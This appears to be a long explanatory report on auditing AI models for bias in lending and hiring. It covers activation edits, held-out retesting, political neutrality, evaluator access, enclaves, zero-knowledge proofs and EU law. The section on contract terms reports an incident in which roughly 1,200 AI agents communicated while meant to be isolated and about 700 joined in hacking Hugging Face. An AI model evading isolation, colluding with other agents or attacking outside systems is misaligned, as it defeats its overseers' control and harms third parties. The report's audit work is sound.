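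Asking the models for a short explanation before the answer reduced the gap to between 0 and 4 points, in a test where Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4. The gap rose again, to between 5 and 8 points, when the prompt also told the models to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet gave different answers to 63 résumés depending on the candidate's identity, and its reasoning never acknowledged this.

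The internal edit requires the parameters, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on four open models. Like the steering audit, it moves each applicant's activations to a neutral point, but it adds nothing afterwards. They averaged the activations for each group on short invented scenarios, and scaled the difference between the averages to get a direction u with a length of 1. The neutral point b is the midpoint between the groups along u. While the model reads a résumé, the edit shifts its activations v to that midpoint, for every word and in every layer:

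v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If White names average 4 along the direction and Black names average 2, every candidate gets a value of 3. Setting the value to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean a gap in favour of Black or female candidates. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, serves here as a measure of general ability.

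| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, realistic prompt | Race gap after edit | Gender gap, realistic prompt | Gender gap after edit | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 75.7%, 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 73.2%, 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.9%, 79.8% |

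The edit also worked in a second setting, with General Motors as the employer and a limit of about the top 10%, where it reduced racial gaps of 2 to 6 points to less than 1 point. This is impressive because the directions came from invented scenarios, not from these résumés.

But the averages hide some failures. With one of the four instructions, the gender gap in Gemma-3 12B grew from 3.6 points to 5.4 after the edit. Overall interview rates changed too. In Mistral, the edit closed the gap almost entirely by lowering the rate for Black candidates from 46% to 33%. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised the rate for both groups to 67%, from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black ones. A bank that made a similar edit could refuse many more people or make many more bad loans, even with no gap between groups. The MMLU score would not reveal this, because it doesn't measure the quality of hiring or lending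 decisions.

### What later studies found

Later work supports the finding about instructions. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 Japanese-style résumés under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no significant difference overall, and the advantage for women grew slightly in Llama 3.3. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompt-based remedies and found both ineffective. Most of the models it tested rated women as more qualified but recommended lower pay for them, so a remedy that equalises ratings could leave the pay gap in place.

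The size of the original gaps is less certain. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched six models for biases that their reasoning did not mention. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. But *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates in a small test with 20 of the résumés from Karvonen and Marks. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no significant effects on scores or rankings in two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Gaps of 10 points may therefore occur only with certain models and prompts. None of these studies repeated the internal edit, so the evidence for it comes from four fairly small models in one kind of job.

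### How a remedy can fail

Bias can return after names are removed, because other details in a résumé can act as proxies. In the Japanese study, removing names almost eliminated the advantage for women, but the male and female versions were then identical, so this result was almost inevitable. Real applications contain other clues, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that details such as hobbies and languages can bring bias back into anonymised résumés. Removing names also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the résumés once a privacy marker replaced the name.

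The internal edit handled one proxy fairly well. When Karvonen and Marks removed other signs of race and added membership of a college alumni group, Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, it favoured the other candidates by 2.1 points. An edit along a single direction can still leave information behind, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that more flexible predictors can often recover a concept after this kind of removal. The best layers to edit also vary. In the mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann, steering reversed decisions mainly in layers 18 to 24, although the racial difference was largest in the last layers.

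A remedy for one group can harm another. The post-training that Wang and colleagues studied helped women and Black candidates but more than doubled the penalty for disability. The direction of a bias can also depend on the setting. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" put those candidates at a disadvantage. A correction that always favours the same group would make one of these biases worse.

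Updating a model can undo the remedy or make it irrelevant. Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished analysing it, so Relman Colfax recommended a method for testing future models instead of one particular alternative. In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred White names, GPT-4o-mini preferred Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, so a correction designed for the first model would have been wrong for the second. A direction identified inside a model has the same problem, because retraining changes the activations it refers to.

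### Retesting on held-out cases

Secret test cases matter as much for the retest as for the first audit, because a company can fit its remedy to known cases even without meaning to cheat. Laufer and colleagues show that if no two applicants are identical, some rule will always be perfectly accurate on one dataset and have no gap between groups on another. For example, the rule could approve exactly the people in the first dataset who repaid and everyone in the second. No bank would use such a rule, but it would pass both tests. The panel therefore needs to retest with cases the company did not see while developing the remedy.

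1. Divide the cases before work on the remedy begins. Give one part to the company and keep the other secret. Agree on the largest acceptable gap and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.
2. Run the old and new systems on the held-out cases, several times each. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, changing a candidate's demographic details altered the shortlist about as much as simply running the model again, or less. Without repeats, the panel could mistake this instability for bias, or for an improvement.
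3. Add new wording, realistic context and proxies that the first audit didn't use.
4. Report the approval rate for every group, including groups outside the original complaint. A gap can close because one group does better or because the other does worse.
5. Measure accuracy on real cases with known outcomes, and count refusals to answer. For loans this takes time, and it covers only the people the bank approved.
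6. Record the exact version of the model, instructions and filters. Repeat the test after any of them changes, with some new cases each time.

As in the first audit, a result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out a gap. For paired yes-or-no decisions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(d / pairs)

where d is again the share of pairs with different answers. Karvonen and Marks had about 222 racial pairs for each instruction. If 5% of them got different answers, the margin would be about 3 points, so a measured gap of zero could conceal a real gap of 2. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,900 pairs. The panel should pass the remedy only if the whole range of plausible gaps lies within the agreed limit.

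### Political slant, where the target is disputed

People may disagree about which fairness measure to use for loans, but each measure gives the panel a standard to test against. For political answers, people also disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that no answer can be fully neutral, because a moderate position is still a position and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Developers also have to choose training data and people to rate the answers, and both choices can introduce a slant.

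They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality instead. The table shows how they apply when a customer asks the bank's chatbot whether the city should cap rents.

| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The customer learns nothing, and refusing only one side's questions is itself a bias |
| Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as what a rent cap is | The choice of fact can imply a view |
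| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer may still sway the customer |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | Consistent answers can still be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own views | It may reinforce them |
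| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different slants | Such a range of models has to exist |

Fisher and colleagues also tested which of these approaches models used in their answers. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o set out several views 99% of the time, while Llama 3.3 took a side without saying so in 8% of answers and DeepSeek's R1 in 21%. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same research, reports that open models were generally more biased. These models are now old, and the researchers chose which approach counted as right for each type of question. For example, they wanted direct answers on universal human rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually presented several views, which someone else could reasonably call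 more neutral.

A panel can measure consistency without settling such disputes. It can ask a model the same question while posing as a user from a conservative state and then as one from a liberal state, or ask it to criticize a politician from each party, and compare the tone, detail and refusal rates. It can then recommend that the company choose an approach, publish it and apply it evenly. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", which would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions and the likely sources of those leanings, with separate versions for different countries.

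America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* argues that government should not decide what slant a model may have. It cites research in which 23 of 24 models leaned left on a set of political tests, but the remedy it proposes is disclosure. The largest developers would have to publish the values they train for and the results of their neutrality tests, and users could switch to another model. This would avoid giving an official body power over political speech, which is a serious risk if a panel can require changes. A panel would still be useful, because somebody has to check whether the published results are true.

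Disclosure has weaknesses too. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. They also note that most current models lean the same way, which limits users' choice. The bank's customers have even less choice, because the bank picks the chatbot's model. The panel could recommend that the bank limit the chatbot's use, so that it explains existing rent rules but declines to say whether they are good policy. The panel could then check that the chatbot declines equally often whichever side the customer seems to be on.

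## Protecting secrets and personal data during an inspection

To trace a bias to its cause or check an edit inside a model, a panel needs parameters, training data or logs, and developers guard these closely. The bank also has reason to protect its records, which describe real borrowers.

### What could leak

The model itself is the most valuable thing a company can lose. A model with 12 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 24 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A thief who copies it avoids the whole cost of training, and the company can't get the copy back. Only full white-box access, in which the auditor can copy the files, creates this risk directly.

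Weaker access can still help someone imitate a model. In distillation, a competitor collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. As Goyal and colleagues note, ordinary query access is enough for this, and outsiders have also used it to work out a model's characteristics and extract training data. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a "coordinated model-distillation campaign". A bias audit would be a poor way to copy a general-purpose model, because thousands of nearly identical loan applications reveal little about the rest of what it does. But they could help a rival lender copy the bank's approval policy.

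Grey-box access reveals some of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can infer the size of a model's layers from its output probabilities. They can do this because the model calculates a logit for every word in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of activations. Suppose the last layer has two activations and the vocabulary has three words, whose logits are the first activation, the second activation and the sum of the two. The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so an auditor who sees all three can tell that the layer has two activations. The same analysis works on a real model, given enough responses. A bias panel doesn't need most of this information. To calculate the measure of confidence that Tripathy and Buckmann used, the panel would need only two logits per application from the company, for "approve" and "deny".

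Outside-the-box access creates most of the risk to trade secrets, because a competitor could use a company's training methods, code and choice of data without seeing the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass on such knowledge.

Personal data can leak from training sets, chat logs and the bank's loan records. An auditor who reads these files sees the data directly, and a model may also reproduce parts of its training data in its answers. Even totals can identify someone. If the panel asks how many of 400 applicants the bank approved, the answer might be 240. If it then asks about the same group without one particular woman and the answer is 239, it knows that the bank approved her. The bank can prevent this by refusing questions about groups that overlap almost completely, or by adding random noise to the totals,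 which Zaccour and colleagues found did little harm to fairness estimates in large files.

Unpublished findings can leak at any level of access, and a company might then have to answer a press story about a draft result that later turns out to be wrong. The panel also has secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that research on access has concentrated on companies' security and often overlooked evaluators' privacy. If the panel runs its secret test applications on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to read them and train the next version to pass.

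### From a research interface to a copy of the model

The table lists four arrangements, from the least exposure to the most.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | What leaves the room | Bias tests that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | The company | Results of approved analyses | Paired tests, plus probes, patching and steering if the interface supports them |
| Visits to company premises | The company | Notes and results that the company has cleared | The same, plus a review of training data, code and internal tests |
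| Evaluators embedded in the company | The company | Reports that the company has checked for confidential material | The same, plus interviews and repeated tests as the model changes |
| Copy on a government's or trusted host's machines | The host | The parameters leave the company, and the host controls what goes further | All tests of the model, including retraining, without showing the company the questions |

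A research interface can let auditors test a model quite deeply without letting them copy its parameters. Casper and colleagues describe this as de facto white-box access. For a steering audit, the panel would upload its texts and 1,000 loan applications. The company's machines would calculate the gender direction, run the model on each application at 11 steering strengths, and return 11,000 risk scores, while the activations stayed on those machines.

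At four bytes per score, the results take up about 44 kilobytes, so the interface can limit downloads without hindering the audit. If it released at most one megabyte a day, smuggling out 24 gigabytes of parameters disguised as results would take about 66 years. The limit doesn't prevent distillation, because a copy can be trained on the model's answers alone. The panel also has to trust that the interface runs the deployed model, and it may have to wait for approval each time it wants to follow up a result with a new analysis.

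On company premises, the panel can also read documents that the company doesn't want to send out. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries use for such visits:

- temporary accounts that switch off automatically
- access only to the files each person needs
- a log of every file an auditor opens
- a ban on wireless connections from outside devices
- background checks, escorts and rooms for reading documents

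These controls take staff time, and a company may have nobody experienced in running them. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the evaluation and using a common standard so that the two sides don't negotiate every term from scratch.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced pilots with four organisations, all concerned with misbehaving models rather than bias. According to its description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company offers material such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. A bias panel could use the same material to find out at which stage of training a gap appeared.

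The actual terms are narrower than the promise. One of the four, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, will work on site for six weeks on devices provided by OpenAI, which must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this isn't comparable to employee-level access. Apollo Research, another of the four, will have six people inside for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

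Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Lack of access to internal messages would matter in a bias audit because they may be the only record that staff noticed a gap and released the model anyway.

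Putting a copy of the model on another organisation's machines gives the panel the most freedom but protects the developer least. The panel can keep its questions secret from the developer and retrain the model to bring out a hidden bias. However, the host becomes a second target for thieves, so it needs security at least as good as the developer's, which would be expensive for a small panel.

None of this applies to the parameters of an open model, such as the Gemma and Llama models in the experiments above, because the panel can download the model and host it itself. If the bank has trained the model further, only the bank's version and its customers' data need protection.

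### Secure enclaves

Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of the trust that these arrangements require. Charnock and colleagues expect these tools to allow deeper access without exposing sensitive information, once they handle large computations more efficiently and are easier to operate.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read. An audit in one would go as follows:

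1. The panel and the company agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
2. The computer loads the program into the enclave.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. Both sides check the signature. The company then sends its model in encrypted form, and the panel sends its test applications the same way.
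5. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The signature proves that the agreed program ran. The two sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way to read the protected memory, for example by measuring the chip's power use. They also have to check the program carefully, because a badly written one could leak the model's parameters in its results. The signature can't show that the company supplied the same model its customers use, unless the live service also runs in an enclave and reports the same model fingerprint.

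Enclaves are the most practical of these tools for a large model, because the chip does its calculations as usual. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the protection slowed most language model queries by less than 7%. All parties have to be online at the same time, an inconvenience that Charnock and colleagues mention. An enclave on a trusted host's machine would also address the main objection to handing over a copy of the model, since the host couldn't read the parameters.

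### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it:

1. The company publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of its parameters. It can't switch to other parameters later without the panel noticing.
2. The two sides agree on a precise claim, such as "the approval gap on these 2,000 applications is below 3 points".
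3. The company runs the calculation and translates each step into equations.
4. It produces a short proof that the committed parameters satisfy all the equations.
5. The panel checks the proof, which takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

A short proof can cover billions of steps because many systems turn the equations into a claim that two polynomials are identical. If the company cheats anywhere, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The panel tests them at one random point out of N possible ones, so

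chance of missing the fraud ≤ d / N

With a degree of one billion and 10³⁸ possible points, this is at most 1 in 10²⁹.

Two systems from 2024 apply zero-knowledge proofs to audits. *FairProof*, by Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, gives an applicant a certificate proving that the model would make the same decision for anyone whose other details are within a stated distance of the applicant's, whatever their protected attribute. ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues present in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, also covers training. The company commits to its dataset and its model's parameters, and proves that training on that dataset produced those parameters. It can then answer auditors' questions about either, with a proof for each answer. ZKAudit does reveal the model's architecture, and it was tested on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

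*FairZK*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), proves a limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and some summary figures about the applicants, without running the model on every record. It could therefore handle a model with 47 million parameters, when earlier fairness proofs had managed hundreds or thousands. A 12-billion-parameter model is still about 250 times as large. Proofs for language models usually show something simpler. For example, *zkLLM*, by Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), proves that a committed model gave a particular answer. The hidden-selection audit by Godinot and colleagues also uses a commitment, but it doesn't prove a fairness figure.

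### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to each other. It suits a common problem in lending, where the bank has the decisions and another organisation, such as a statistics agency, has records of the applicants' race. The simplest version uses two computers under separate control.

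1. The bank writes 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, then splits each number into two random-looking shares. Using remainders after division by 101, it could split a 1 into 57 and 45, because 57 + 45 = 102, which leaves 1.
2. It sends one share to each computer. The agency does the same with a number that is 1 for people in group A and 0 for everyone else. Neither computer can learn anything from one share alone.
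3. To count all the approvals, each computer adds up its own shares. The two sums together give the total.
4. To count the approvals in group A, the computers have to multiply each decision x by the group number y. They use shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, all prepared in advance. They reveal only x − a and y − b, and then apply

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

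5. They combine their shares of the final totals, and the panel calculates the gap.

For an approved applicant in group A, x and y are both 1. If a is 7 and b is 4, then c is 28, and the formula gives 28 − 24 − 21 + 18 = 1. The computers see only the differences, −6 and −3, which don't reveal x or y to anyone who doesn't know a and b.

The method keeps the records private as long as the two operators don't share what they hold with each other. It doesn't prove that the bank entered its real decisions. Counting approvals this way takes little computation. *PUMA*, by Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), showed that a whole language model can be run this way too, but doing so is slow because it involves billions of multiplications and the computers have to keep exchanging messages.

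| Method | What it establishes | What the panel must trust | Measured cost | Largest model in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave (Zhu and colleagues) | The agreed program ran | The chip's maker and the program | Usually less than 7% extra time | 70 billion parameters |
| Proof of a fairness limit (FairZK) | The committed model meets the limit | The summary figures about applicants | 343 seconds | 47 million |
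| Proof of one answer (zkLLM) | The committed model gave this answer | That the bank uses the committed model | Under 15 minutes | 13 billion |
| Multiparty computation (PUMA) | The result, without revealing the inputs | That the operators don't collude and the inputs are real | About 5 minutes per word or part of a word | 7 billion |

The paired test for a 2-point gap discussed earlier needed 2,180 answers. Proving them one after another at zkLLM's speed would take up to 23 days. PUMA would take about a week if each answer were one word, and longer if the applications were long. An ordinary test of this size takes minutes or hours. Newer systems may well be faster than zkLLM and PUMA.

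### Why a proof can't replace an inquiry

A proof establishes only the claim that the two sides agreed to test. A bank that selects its records the way Fukuchi and colleagues describe could validly prove a gap of zero in those records and still have a large gap among all its applicants. So the panel has to choose the data, or at least the rule for selecting it.

The more serious problem is that auditors often don't know the right question at the start. Cyberey and colleagues found a clear gender gap in Llama-3.1-8B's credit ratings only after steering led them to try strongly gendered names. A company could have truthfully proved the small gap in their first test, and the audit would have ended there. ZKAudit allows further questions, but the company must prepare a proof for each, and the panel can't browse the training data for something it didn't expect. Proofs are therefore better for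 routine checks, such as confirming each month that an agreed gap is still within its limit, than for a first investigation.

### What the contract lets a panel ask and publish

Technical controls limit what an auditor can take away, but a contract usually decides what the auditor may ask and what they may tell the public. A 2026 inquiry at OpenAI shows how much these terms matter, although it concerned misbehaving AI agents, not bias. In July, about 1,200 of the company's agents found a way to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated, and roughly 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The primary source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's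 offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

Both sides agreed on seven questions in advance, including which models took part, what they did and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI asked for the question of whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement ruled out other questions, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's planned fixes would work. A bank could offer similar terms, letting a panel measure the approval gap but not investigate its cause or test the remedy.

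OpenAI also controlled the evidence. The researchers couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' activity, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided 1,196 records chosen by a much simpler search. The researchers then took 100 random messages between agents and looked for each sender in their records. They concluded that the agents in their data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. A bias panel could use a similar check by independently finding a random sample of recent applicants and seeing whether the bank's file includes them.

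OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's report before publication. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They had secured the right to describe the terms of the inquiry, and they stated that no unmarked redaction was important to their conclusions. Readers can see roughly what is missing, but they must take METR's word for how much it matters.

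The researchers also wrote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A panel with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this. In a letter to Altman two weeks later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised concerns about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

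On September 18, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It covers AI risks in general, and its signatories include Casper and Bogen. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No payment depends on what they find.
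2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Non-disclosure agreements are narrow, and evaluators can speak directly to the company's board. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
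4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance by suing them, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do similar work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The November pilots meet some of these conditions. Transluce can say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report. But OpenAI can request redactions of any "non-public information", which is broader than the letter's list, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If an audit of a bank's lending model had that last restriction, the public might never learn about the system that decides their loans.

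Apollo's terms are better on unfavourable findings. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the same rule, a bias audit panel would have good reason to test an employee's tip itself. Tips about past decisions, such as why the bank ignored an earlier warning, would be harder to confirm with a test.

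Companies also want time to respond. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. The delay makes sense for a security flaw, because criminals could exploit it as soon as they read about it. But a gap in approval rates continues to affect applicants while the panel waits. If a bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and 500 people from group B apply each month, a three-month delay means 300 fewer approvals for group B than at group A's rate. Some of that difference may have a legitimate cause, so the bank should get a chance to correct errors, but a few weeks is probably enough.

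*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does it and what the public learns, because they hold the information evaluators need. Companies that only use AI rarely get the developer's information. A bank may therefore agree to all of the panel's requests and still be unable to meet them, unless its contract with the developer already allows for audits.

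### Weighing secrecy against access

The companies' strongest argument is that a leak of parameters is permanent. Each additional person or machine with access increases the risk, and a dishonest evaluator could do a lot of harm. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain the risk. They base this largely on other industries, where outside inspectors routinely handle confidential material. The comparison is imperfect, because few of those inspectors could copy a company's main product onto a memory stick. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to stop auditors from copying a model. It is a much weaker reason to refuse testing, because a research interface or an enclave can prevent copying while still allowing probes and steering.

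The panel and the developer can also negotiate which kind of access the panel gets. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. If the panel only wants to measure a gap between groups, the developer could offer unlimited test applications instead of activations. This would be a bad trade if the panel suspected falsified answers, because extra queries alone did not help to detect them.

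Personal data call for a different compromise because the people at risk, the bank's customers, have no part in the negotiation. The panel could analyse individual records on the bank's premises and take away only totals with added noise. Secrecy is hardest to justify for the main result. A panel can publish the gap, its margin of error, the number of applications and the version of the model without revealing any model parameters or identifying any customers. Explaining the cause of the gap may require details of the training data. A short redaction there does less damage if the panel can disclose it and explain how it affected the conclusions.

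## Legal powers to demand access

A company can refuse a panel's terms unless a law requires it to open its systems. Under the main European and American laws, public authorities, the experts they appoint, and people who sue can demand access, so an independent panel would usually have to work through one of them. Many of the newest US audit laws and bills cover only catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons, and not bias.

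### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness or screens job applicants. Market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce these duties. For a bank's lending system, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 74*.

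The supervisor can demand full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that its tasks require, over a remote connection where appropriate. To get source code, it must give reasons and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted checks based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient. It must keep everything it obtains confidential.

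Bias is within scope, because the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. It is less clear whether a supervisor could demand the parameters. Article 74 mentions source code, the program that runs a model, but not the parameters. Annex VII does mention them, but it gives access to the organisations that certify certain systems before sale, and lending software doesn't need that certificate. A supervisor can therefore count on outside-the-box access to a lending model, but might have to argue for white-box access.

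Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, a separate way to get access. Each country publishes a list of these bodies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows both the old and new wording. Originally, such a body could request documents on high-risk systems itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, it has had to ask the authority, which must supply the material without undue delay and, if necessary, get it from the developer or the bank. But the new right covers any information or documentation under the Act, and these bodies keep any powers other laws give them to question companies directly.

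If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a high-risk system breaks equality law, the body can ask the authority to organise technical tests and can be closely involved in them. This is the nearest thing in the Act to a bias audit on request. The same duty of confidentiality applies. An independent panel could use Article 77 only if it were a public body responsible for enforcing these rights, but it could help an equality body design the tests.

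### Later dates and wider use of sensitive data

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties that these powers are meant to enforce. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for lending was 2 August 2026. The powers in Article 74 still apply from that date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, but supervisors have no high-risk duties to enforce against lenders until December 2027.

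The high-risk rules also exempt a model that the bank puts into service before 2 December 2027, until somebody significantly changes its design. A bank that starts using its model in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, and might dispute whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

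The Omnibus also makes it easier for companies to test their own AI for bias. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act used to let only the providers of high-risk systems, broadly their developers, process such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, such as the bank, and to providers of all other AI systems and models. The use must be "strictly necessary". *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the Commission had proposed the looser test of "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter one.

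Under the conditions in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The poor results that Zaccour and colleagues got from synthetic data should help it show this. But the company may not transfer the sensitive data to other parties or let them access it. The bank can therefore calculate its own approval gap between ethnic groups, but it can't rely on Article 4a to give the panel the records. The panel would need another legal basis, or it could send the bank its analysis program and receive only totals.

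An audit by sex or age is simpler because EU law doesn't class either as especially sensitive data. Article 4a doesn't require deployers, or providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias.

### General-purpose models and appointed experts

The Act's strongest access power applies to the developers of general-purpose models, such as the one the bank buys. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. These powers start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's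 *Article 92*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access that the European Commission can demand. This may include a model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs, which patching and steering require. The access may match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would track the evaluators, which would help keep test cases secret. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

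Experts must declare their interests, protect business secrets and maintain suitable security. The Commission also considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, or have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission normally chooses experts from people who answered an open call or from the Act's scientific panel, so members of a bias panel could apply.

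It is less certain that the Commission would use this power for bias. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions discrimination. But the code of practice for these models lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination by a popular model across thousands of employers might qualify as a systemic risk, but an approval gap at one bank almost certainly wouldn't.

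The Omnibus adds a power over finished products. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the AI Office usually supervises that system too. It can order access and explanations, inspect offices, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. A company that does not comply faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers could matter for a hiring tool sold by a model developer, once the high-risk duties apply. The financial supervisor still oversees lending systems that banks themselves provide.

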